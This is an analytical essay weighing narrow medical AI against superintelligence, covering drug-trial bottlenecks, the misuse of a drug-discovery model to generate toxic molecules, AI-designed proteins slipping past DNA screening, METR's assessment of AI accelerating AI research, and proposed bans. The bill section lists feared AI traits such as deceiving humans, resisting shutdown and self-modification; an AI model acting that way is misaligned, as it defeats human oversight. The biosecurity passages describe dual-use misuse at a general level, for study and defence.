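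Javorsky argues that AI does best where the rules are complete and feedback is instant, as in chess. Biology has no complete set of rules for predicting what a drug will do. She estimates that simulating one human body for a week would take the age of the universe, even if computer chips covered the Earth. Cancer is especially hard because cells within a single tumour can go wrong in different ways.

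The simulation estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because AlphaFold could learn from laboratory measurements instead of simulating every atom. But this supports another of her points, that somebody has to take the measurements.

Most of medicine has no archive as good as the one AlphaFold learned from. American hospitals designed their electronic records mainly for billing. Javorsky says that up to 70% of biomedical findings don't hold up when other researchers repeat the work, and an AI trained on those findings would learn the mistakes too. She also reports that 97% of cures in mice fail in humans, so animal data is a poor substitute for human data. Some measurements are also hard to make. The news site Transformer points out that measuring a cell's contents kills it, so researchers can't watch the same tumour cells evolve.

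More intelligence can't shorten the wait for trial results. Trials for cancer or Alzheimer's often have to follow patients for five or six years. The COVID vaccines, which people often cite as proof that medicine can move fast, took about nine months. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology's podcast that COVID was unusually easy to study because symptoms appear 7 to 10 days after exposure, and that scientists had already spent a decade on mRNA technology.

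Even a drug that works may never reach patients. Researchers used AI to discover halicin, an antibiotic, and validated it in 2020, but nobody can buy it. Doctors save new antibiotics for infections that resist the old ones, so sales are too low to repay the cost of trials. Regulation can have a similar effect, because a drug that works very well in 30% of patients may fail a trial that measures only the average result.

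Her evidence that extra intelligence hasn't helped is weaker. She says medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, only 73 days by 2020, while cancer mortality and drug approvals stayed largely flat. But having more papers isn't the same as having more intelligence, and a smarter system might make good sense of the papers nobody has time to read. Cancer mortality also hasn't been flat. The age-adjusted American death rate has fallen by about a third since the early 1990s, though much of that came from people giving up smoking. Her remark that there are already more good scientists than laboratories can support is better evidence for her view.

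Javorsky still wants more AI in medicine. She supports systems that read mammograms, predict whether a compound will be toxic, or help surgeons find the edge of a tumour. Each of these has good data to learn from, such as mammograms that radiologists have labelled. She would also pay for more data, and cites UK Biobank, a project that has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years. AI might also lower the cost of manufacturing treatments such as CAR-T therapy, which uses modified immune cells to attack cancer and can cost more than $400,000 per patient.

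She compares the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with the $540 billion that she says private investors will spend on building superintelligence in 2026. But most of those investors wouldn't have given the money to cancer research instead.

### Amodei's case for a century of progress in a decade

Dario Amodei has the opposite interest, because his company, Anthropic, sells general AI models. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI, equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", would produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, this would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

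Despite his prediction, Amodei agrees with Javorsky that poor data, the slow pace of the physical world and the complexity of living things limit what intelligence can do in biology. He compares the situation to an air force that has run out of planes and would gain little from more pilots. He disagrees with her about how severe these limits are and how long they would last.

Amodei thinks intelligence matters so much in biology because a few discoveries drive most of the progress. These are mainly new ways to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He estimates that about one is made each year and that together they arguably account for more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the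 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so a huge number of AI researchers could work on many at once. Amodei guesses that AI could make them at least ten times as often.

The CRISPR example is less clear than he suggests. Scientists spent part of those 25 years on experiments to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria, and thinking harder probably couldn't have replaced that work.

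He has a better answer to the problem of missing data. He expects AI to act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, tells people or robots how to run them, and invents new instruments, so it would produce much of the data that Javorsky says is missing. The limits of current robots may slow this down. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a longevity company, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research, which takes many small decisions and a delicate touch. But people could do the lab work by hand for some time, as they did when outside laboratories tested Claude's protein designs.

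Even some people who want AI development to slow down think superintelligence could bring cures forward by many decades. Suppose researchers without AI would cure cancer in 2200, and AGI arrives in 2035. If the AGI found a cure almost at once, and testing and delivery took another five years, patients would have it in 2040, 160 years early. If three attempts of eight years each failed first, it would still arrive more than 130 years early. Trials add a fixed delay, which looks small compared with a wait of more than a century.

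This is the strongest argument for expecting a large gain, but it assumes that most of the time before 2200 would be spent thinking rather than measuring. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole can speed up at most tenfold. Amodei's prediction therefore holds only if unavoidable waiting makes up no more than about a tenth of the time that biological progress would otherwise take. He thinks running many experiments in parallel would keep it that low. Javorsky clearly thinks the share is much larger, and nobody has measured it.

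### Whether biology needs better algorithms

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of Javorsky's essay. In *F Cancer*, he, like her, rejects the idea that the right algorithm would make cancer disappear, and he calls Amodei's claims about doubling the human lifespan within a decade "deluded". But he thinks she underestimates how helpful better algorithms would be and how far away they are. He thinks beating cancer will take both institutional reform and a deeper kind of AI that can reason about chemistry and biology. Until then, he expects AI to help mainly by giving researchers better tools.

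Marcus quotes David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, as saying that general language models were "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry because they had learned human language instead. Angelo (2026) reports in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* that Ricks estimated predicting a protein's structure to be perhaps one-thousandth of the kinds of problems in drug discovery. Ricks wants companies to build many more narrow models for the rest.

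Ricks knows the drug business well, and his company pays for AI, so he has little reason to disparage it. But his remark about general models soon became outdated. He made it by early March 2026, and by August Claude was designing proteins that bound to their targets, although it relied on specialist models to do so. His one-thousandth estimate matters more here, because if drug discovery involves a thousand different problems, each needing its own data, building narrow tools for all of them will take a long time.

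### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

The FDA, the American drug regulator, had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives early 2027 as the expected date of a decision. Whether AI discovered the drug is debatable, because its developers used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

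The standard count is from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* It lists 75 compounds from AI-focused companies that had entered human trials since 2015. In 2023, 67 were still in trials, or about 1% of all drugs in clinical development, according to IntuitionLabs. AIplusInfo's *AI Health Care* counts more than 173 programmes by early 2026. That number is less reliable because the article compares it with 24 in late 2023, which was the number that had finished Phase I, not the number in trials.

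The table combines the FDA's description of each phase, as AIAIAI.FYI reports it, with the counts used in the 2024 analysis. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* lists those counts.

| Phase | Main question | Usual length | Drugs that usually move on | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% | 21 of 24 |
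| II | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | 4 of 10 |
| III | Is it better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | No record yet |

Jayatunga and colleagues compared the Phase I result with a historical rate of 40% to 65%, which makes AI look better than a comparison with the FDA's 70% does. Their historical rate for Phase II was about 40%, the same as the AI result. The Phase II result comes from only ten drugs, so one more success would have raised it to 50%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

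*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a sensible explanation for the pattern. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule behaves well in the body, and AI seems to be good at designing such molecules. Phase II tests whether hitting the chosen target helps patients, which depends on understanding the disease. This fits Javorsky's view that knowledge of human biology is the scarcer resource. But *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports the objection that the drugs may also have passed Phase I easily because many companies chose well-studied targets with fewer safety risks. Companies often report the outcomes themselves, and they don't all define "AI-discovered" the same way.

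If the Phase I advantage is real and nothing else changes, the overall gain is modest. About 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase I normally win approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. Raising the Phase I success rate to 87.5% would lift that to between 10% and 17%, depending on which historical Phase I rate is right. The drugs that showed this advantage came from the AI of several years ago, so they are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do and better evidence about the narrow tools that people propose to use instead.

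### How much time instant discovery would save

AI shortened the early development of rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, by roughly three years, but the human trials have already taken longer than that. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, this took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, and the first human trial began in 2021. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that a later trial of 71 patients found signs that higher doses improved lung function. About five years after human testing began, the FDA still hadn't approved the drug.

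The next table extends this to a typical drug, using 4.5 years for discovery and the median of 8.3 years for clinical development given in *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. It leaves out smaller steps, such as safety tests in animals.

| Case | Discovery | Clinical development | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | 4.5 years | 8.3 years | 12.8 years | None |
| Discovery as fast as rentosertib's | 1.5 years | 8.3 years | 9.8 years | 3 years |
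| Instant discovery | None | 8.3 years | 8.3 years | 4.5 years |
| Usual discovery, trials twice as fast | 4.5 years | 4.2 years | 8.7 years | 4.1 years |
| Instant discovery, one-year trials | None | 1 year | 1 year | 11.8 years |

Making discovery instant would cut total development time by about a third, only slightly more than halving the length of trials would. Instant discovery would save a smaller share for cancer drugs because their three trial phases take 10.8 years on average, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

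Still, cancer kills more than 188,000 people every week, according to Transformer, so a treatment that cured every cancer, if such a thing were possible, could prevent about 44 million deaths by arriving 4.5 years sooner.

The table also assumes that researchers would find the drug within a few years anyway. For a disease that nobody knows how to treat, discovery might take decades, and the time saved would be much closer to the 160 years in the earlier example. Intelligence could also produce more cures without speeding up any of them. More than nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, so a system that could reliably pick the drugs that would succeed might get up to 12 times as many approvals from the same number of trials. That would partly answer Javorsky's point that nobody can increase the supply of patients. The Phase II results suggest that AI couldn't do this by 2023.

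Even if trials are slow, there is still a reason to hurry. If every cure takes eight years to test, launching superintelligence a year later still delays every cure by a year. The case for hurrying would be weaker if there were evidence that superintelligence would find few cures that people wouldn't soon find without it.

### Whether better drugs would shorten the trials

Amodei expects the trials to get faster too. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need a huge trial to tell the benefit from chance. As a rule of thumb, doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter. He suggests a very good drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

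Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who works on trial reform, disputes this in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She points out that a drug's chance of success is separate from how long it takes to prove that the drug works. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7% of Phase III trials, compared with about 57.8% for drugs in general, because results in one type of rat predict results in humans unusually well. The trials still take three to five years and 10,000 to 16,000 patients, since researchers have to wait for enough participants to break a bone. Each trial costs between $500 million and $1 billion, and only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

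Osteoporosis trials are strong evidence that choosing better candidates won't shorten trials by itself. They're weaker evidence against Amodei's view, because he predicts drugs that work much better, not just drugs more likely to work a little. But even a perfect osteoporosis drug would need a trial long enough for patients on the existing treatment to have fractures. Testing a drug against ageing would be harder still, because researchers might have to follow people for decades.

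Amodei and Teslo both want better surrogate endpoints, which are early signs, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predict whether a patient will benefit. AI could help find them, but it needs data from human trials, which run at today's pace. Institutions add further delays. Teslo says it took 12 years to get bone density approved as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials, mainly because companies held the data separately, funding was weak and the approval process was slow. She also recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee can approve most early trials without a second review by the regulator. People in the industry told her that Australian sites start giving patients a drug about twice as quickly as American ones.

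In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei made the regulatory problem a larger part of his argument. He put the usual time in the regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years and warned that, without reform, a flood of AI-designed drugs would "jam or overload this system." He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests and trial participants. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) sets the reasonable condition that developers test such models against what happened to real patients, not just against other models.

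These reforms seem to need political will more than superintelligence. A government that wanted faster trials could copy Australia's rules next year.

### The same limits apply to narrower tools

If, as Javorsky argues, data, trials and incentives hold medicine back, refusing to build superintelligence gives up less than its supporters claim. But narrower AI faces the same obstacles. *The Roadmap Forward*, the plan that accompanies her essay, says the AI projects it recommends "will fail to meet their potential" under the present system. Opponents of superintelligence who rely on her essay therefore can't also promise that narrow tools will soon cure cancer.

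However, the limits may not affect narrow and general AI equally. Amodei's virtual biologist might be able to arrange a trial, design a new microscope and persuade 11 laboratories to share their records, none of which a toxicity predictor can do. A reader made a similar objection to Teslo on Asimov Press, saying that Amodei had in mind something very different from today's narrow systems for generating drug candidates. If a capable organiser could remove some of the obstacles, general systems would gain more than narrow ones from removing them. Such an organiser might not have to be superintelligent, though, since Claude has already helped one person at Mithril Medicine coordinate outside laboratories.

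A long prohibition would also do less harm if people used the time to collect data and improve trials. A more intelligent analyst cannot shorten a study that follows patients for 20 years. If researchers start such studies now, a superintelligence built in 2046 could use the results at once, while one built in 2030 would have to wait for many of them. This supports both Javorsky's proposals and a slower approach to superintelligence, but only if somebody pays for the studies.

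Trey Ideker, who leads a federally funded cancer programme, told Fortune (2025) that he expected AI and big data to make a "massive dent" in cancer within eight years, but not to solve it alone. His forecast fits most of this evidence. Some people who would benefit from a cure are willing to wait for it. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her a roughly one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as saying that she would wait "a little longer for a cure" if that let people approach AI more carefully. A short delay is easier to accept than never having a cure, and patients who are already ill may feel differently about waiting.

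## Dangers that special-purpose systems carry themselves

Special-purpose AI can be dangerous too, though people who offer it as an alternative to superintelligence usually assume that it's safe as well as useful. People can do a great deal of harm with a system that only knows about molecules, even if the system itself is unlikely to seize control of anything. And a system that only does AI research could help its owner build the superintelligence that a ban aims to prevent.

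### A drug-discovery model turned to poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses AI to look for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. Its software proposes molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to those that look toxic. In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to talk about how someone might misuse such software. The staff had never considered this, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). When they changed the software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, it listed 40,000 molecules within hours. Some were known chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, and the software rated many of the new ones as more toxic than VX.

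Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers were too uneasy even to narrow down the list by computer. The molecules are therefore only predictions, and some may be harmless or impossible to make. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told the magazine that past weapons programmes had repeatedly struggled to put theory into practice. She thought it might be too early to regulate.

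Her doubts about the new molecules are reasonable, but the software also produced weapons that certainly work. It took less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, so a cap on computing power wouldn't have stopped it, and neither would a limit on how broad an AI system can be. Removing the dangerous knowledge would be awkward, because some Alzheimer's drugs act on the same target in the body as VX, and the company had used the software to look for such drugs.

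The researchers suggested checking users' credentials, offering such models through an online service that restricts what people can request, and setting up a hotline for reporting misuse. These are sensible precautions for new models, but they don't address copies people already have.

### Proteins that screening software missed

Laboratories usually order the DNA for a newly designed protein from a company, and the large suppliers check orders for dangerous genes. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested those checks by using freely available AI design software to produce altered versions of hazardous proteins that might still work. They produced more than 75,000 versions, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and the screening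 software didn't catch them consistently.

The team then worked with four DNA companies to write and install a fix, according to its summary, *The Paraphrase Project*. The engineering news site GlobalSpec reports that the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. Again, nobody made the proteins, so we don't know how many would have been harmful. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that making them would be a valuable check, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it. The team also withheld some of its data and asked a non-profit to decide who may see it.

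This is encouraging for people who think defences can keep up, because researchers found the gap and closed most of it without waiting for an attack. James Diggans, who worked on the study and runs biosecurity at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, says the company has referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. He thinks the number of people who really want to misuse DNA may be close to zero. But the low count of suspicious orders is weaker evidence because his own study showed that the software could miss them. The number of people with such intentions also isn't always zero, as shown by Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that stockpiled sarin.

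The fix helps with variants of proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre says that predicting which future proteins will be dangerous is a significant challenge still to come. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) adds that laboratories are beginning to use machines that make DNA on site. No outside company sees what DNA a laboratory makes this way, so the manufacturers would have to build screening into the machines.

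### Which biological models cause the most concern

According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. The closest result is 16 working viruses, designed with AI, that infect bacteria.

Their review also finds that AI helps much more with computer work than with laboratory work. In one study, novices who used chatbots were about four times as accurate on biosecurity-related computer tasks as novices with only the internet. But in a randomised trial with 153 people, chatbots from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Both studies tested general models, and those in the trial are now old. Another analysis argues that such trials make laboratory skill look like a bigger obstacle than it is.

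The tools vary a lot in risk. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment that rated 13 of 57 leading tools "red", meaning high concern, and 15 "amber", meaning that they need case-by-case review. The other 29, about half, received neither label. Anyone can freely download eight of the 13 red tools, going by the percentage Chan and colleagues give. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards.

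In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe these tools as "narrow but highly capable", which is what supporters of special-purpose AI ask for. In one respect they are harder to make safe than a chatbot. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request, but a protein model works with sequences and has no information about what the user wants them for. Chan and colleagues conclude that most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

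Biological models are also harder to test than chatbots. Developers often check a chatbot by having people try to misuse it. Doing the same with a biological model could mean designing a new virus and finding out how deadly it is. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* considers this too dangerous and costly, and recommends that governments regularly review the published evidence instead.

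Filtering the training data gives only partial protection here too. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect people, but other researchers later gave it a modest amount of the missing ability by training it further.

Chan and colleagues recommend several safeguards, including vetted access to the riskiest models, better screening of DNA orders and human approval before an automated laboratory does anything hazardous. They emphasise access most, because a developer who releases a model openly can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. They also rate protein design as a moderate risk by itself and a higher one when the user has access to DNA synthesis or an AI agent runs the work. In a July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also gives special attention to biological tools that agents operate. A regulator who assessed each narrow model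 separately would miss the risk added by combining it with DNA synthesis or an agent.

### AI that does AI research

A system that only wrote code and designed training runs would have a narrow subject, but it would be dangerous in a way that no protein model is, because it would produce more capable AI.

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up this work is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing around 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

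The estimate is based largely on an index that combines scores from many tests. The table gives the results as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
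| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. But Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the gains may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

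Outsiders can't properly check the main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to protect information that could accelerate other developers. That reason is plausible, and it also shows why the danger is hard to contain, since a discovery about how to train models is useful to every rival who learns it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

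### How the speed-up might grow

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic said in an early November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Based on METR's findings, she thinks Anthropic had already met it. She also argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

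Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about ten times as much research work. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. Suppose each normally contributes one unit a year. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must contribute three units to double the total from two to four. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the researchers' work, and tripling that pace takes nine times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty about how much faster algorithms must improve, she gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

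Nobody has measured whether work and experiments matter equally. If work counted for two-thirds instead of half, the range would be roughly three to five times. Staff may also overestimate how much a tool helps them. Even at three times, AI would be doing much more than saving researchers some typing.

The larger worry is that better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reads the evidence similarly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team found no obvious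 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

One year at one company is weak evidence for such a forecast. Cotra's own point about easy ideas running out also counts against it, since AI would have to help more and more just to keep the present pace. But even if the forecast is wrong, an opponent of superintelligence has reason to worry about these tools, because AI research is the field where better tools most directly bring superintelligence closer.

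### What a permit for narrow AI would have to exclude

Anthropic's research runs on Claude, a general-purpose model, so METR's findings don't show that a truly narrow system could do the same. AI research may need mathematics and good judgement about experiments as well as coding, but it probably doesn't need medicine or law. Jha's pruned version of Qwen coded almost as well with half its experts removed, which suggests that a company could remove much of a model and keep its coding skill.

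Such a system could slip through a rule that looked only at breadth. Even Aguirre's ban on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence wouldn't cover it, because it would lack generality, although his caps on computing power might. A law that permits narrow AI therefore has to consider the field a tool serves as well as how many fields it covers. It would need exceptions for the riskiest biological and chemical models, and for AI that builds AI. (One US bill, which the next section discusses, uses a list of precursor traits.)

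The exception for biology looks manageable because only a minority of biology tools are worrying, and mammogram readers aren't among them. An exception for AI research is harder to manage, because a coding tool that helps hospitals and banks write software could also help an AI laboratory. Safety researchers use the same tools to study how models go wrong. Regulating how large developers train new models would probably work better than restricting coding tools for everyone.

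### How these dangers compare with superintelligence

| | Biological or chemical design model | AI that does AI research | Superintelligence, as its opponents describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act for harm to occur? | Someone has to make a harmful design and release it, deliberately or by accident | Developers have to keep using it to build stronger AI, with no bad intentions required | Nobody, once it is running |
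| Can people contain it? | A design does nothing on a screen, but nobody can recall a downloaded model or an escaped virus | The leading systems run in a few companies' data centres, but their discoveries can spread | Probably not |
| Can ordinary regulation handle it? | Largely, if it covers access, DNA orders and laboratories | Perhaps, if inspectors can see inside companies and act within months | Only before anyone builds it |

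The danger of a special-purpose system depends most on how many steps people have to carry out themselves. Someone who wants to misuse a protein model still has to obtain materials and do skilled work, and each step gives others a chance to intervene. A check at a DNA company can therefore be useful even when the model has no safeguards. These steps offer less protection if Nielsen is right that some recipe for ruin is cheap and easy to follow. He accepts that a specialised biology model could help someone find it, a danger that a ban on superintelligence would leave in place.

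A regulator of AI research needs to know how fast the models are improving and why. It can't wait for someone to do something obviously wrong, because the harmful step may look like ordinary work at a successful company. METR came closer to learning this than any outsider had before, but only at Anthropic's invitation. Unlike a bank under inspection, Anthropic could redact whatever wasn't public, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

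Some of the companies say they want more scrutiny. Anthropic's Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the idea. In September 2026, Amodei also urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. At the time, METR was halfway through the work that found Anthropic's pace had doubled.

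## How proposed bans draw the line between tools and superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence that still allows medical AI needs a rule to separate the two. A company needs to know before it trains a system whether the system will be legal, and a court needs criteria it can check. Campaigners and lawmakers have drafted several such rules. Some define the forbidden system by what it can do, while others cap the computing power that goes into a system or restrict it to certain subjects.

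### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its preamble welcomes AI tools for the health and prosperity they may bring, and contrasts them with superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a ban on developing it that would last until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it.

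The Statement distinguishes tools from superintelligence but doesn't define the boundary between them. That's reasonable in a petition that needed the support of people as different as Yoshua Bengio and Stephen Fry. As a law, it would restrict very little for now, because a single weakness, such as miscounting objects, might be enough to exempt a system.

The conditions are also vague, because nobody has the job of deciding when scientists agree or how many dissenters would prevent a consensus. Yampolskiy, who thinks control is impossible, would presumably never join one. Scientists usually come to agree that a medicine is safe after testing it on thousands of people, but nobody can test a superintelligence without first building one, which the prohibition forbids. On this reading, the first condition can't be met and the ban is permanent, whatever the signatories intended.

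That reading is too strong, because scientists can sometimes agree about a danger before they run the experiment. Physicists on the Manhattan Project correctly calculated that an atomic explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. But they understood nuclear reactions far better than anyone now understands the inner workings of an AI model. Researchers could meet the condition by developing a comparably good theory of how AI systems behave, which is roughly what Bengio hopes for, but until they do, the prohibition has no foreseeable end.

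Public buy-in is easier to measure, and the next section covers the polls. But the Statement doesn't specify which public has to agree. For example, most Americans might support a project that most of the world opposed.

### A treaty based on computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, mainly restricts the computing power that developers may use, because nobody can measure whether a system is superintelligent before it exists. It would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations (individual steps of arithmetic). Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and let inspectors monitor them. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to register it. Sixteen of those chips would need about two years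 at full speed to perform 10^24 operations, so smaller clusters are unlikely to exceed the limit.

An inspector can check such a rule, but it sorts systems by training computation rather than by breadth of ability. AlphaFold 2 would be legal. DeepMind trained it with 34,000 core-hours, or at most about 7.5 × 10^21 operations, which is well below even the lower threshold. But the largest version of ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations. That is slightly over the cap, even though ESM3 was trained on proteins and can't write prose.

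The draft deals with this through exceptions. An international technical body could authorise work in fields it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and could allow training runs above the cap under its supervision. The cap is therefore only a first filter, and officials would draw the line between tools and superintelligence case by case. They would have to decide, for example, whether a general model that a company promised to use only for medicine counted as medical technology.

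The draft also restricts research into better AI algorithms, since they could let someone build a much more capable system without exceeding the cap. This is severe, because researchers would have to abandon some ideas that don't need a large computer. But without this restriction, the cap would gradually become ineffective, as Miotti expects of any limit on hardware.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit

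Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23 (S. 5493 in the Senate). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, ban certain "precursor" traits, and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

The definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between those two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, applied the term to systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and to systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said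 the company's new model, Astra, might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it did, a product that went on sale that day would have been superintelligence under the summary's definition.

The introduced bill sets a higher bar. Its text covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also use "exceeds". A system that only matched human performance would therefore fall outside this part of the ban. But "human" could mean an average adult or the best expert in each field. Leading models already outperform the average adult on many written tests, so a court's choice between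 these meanings could decide whether some current systems are legal.

A system also counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, however broad or narrow its abilities are. This test describes what opponents fear better than a count of tasks does, but it would be very hard to apply because a regulator can't have a model attempt these things.

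The precursor ban goes further. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them, including inside a company. Between them, Reason and Roll Call identify five abilities on the list:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
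- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The September 3 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also gave resistance to shutdown commands as an example of an ability the sponsors wanted to ban.

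The temporary pause is based on computing power instead of abilities, and covers systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, ten times the treaty draft's cap. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general models that may pose systemic risks, and outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about twice as many operations. According to Stan, the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call.

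This pause would end when a government department was ready, even if no one had learned to control more capable systems. It has no deadline, so a president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving the department's jobs unfilled. One who liked AI could end it sooner by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

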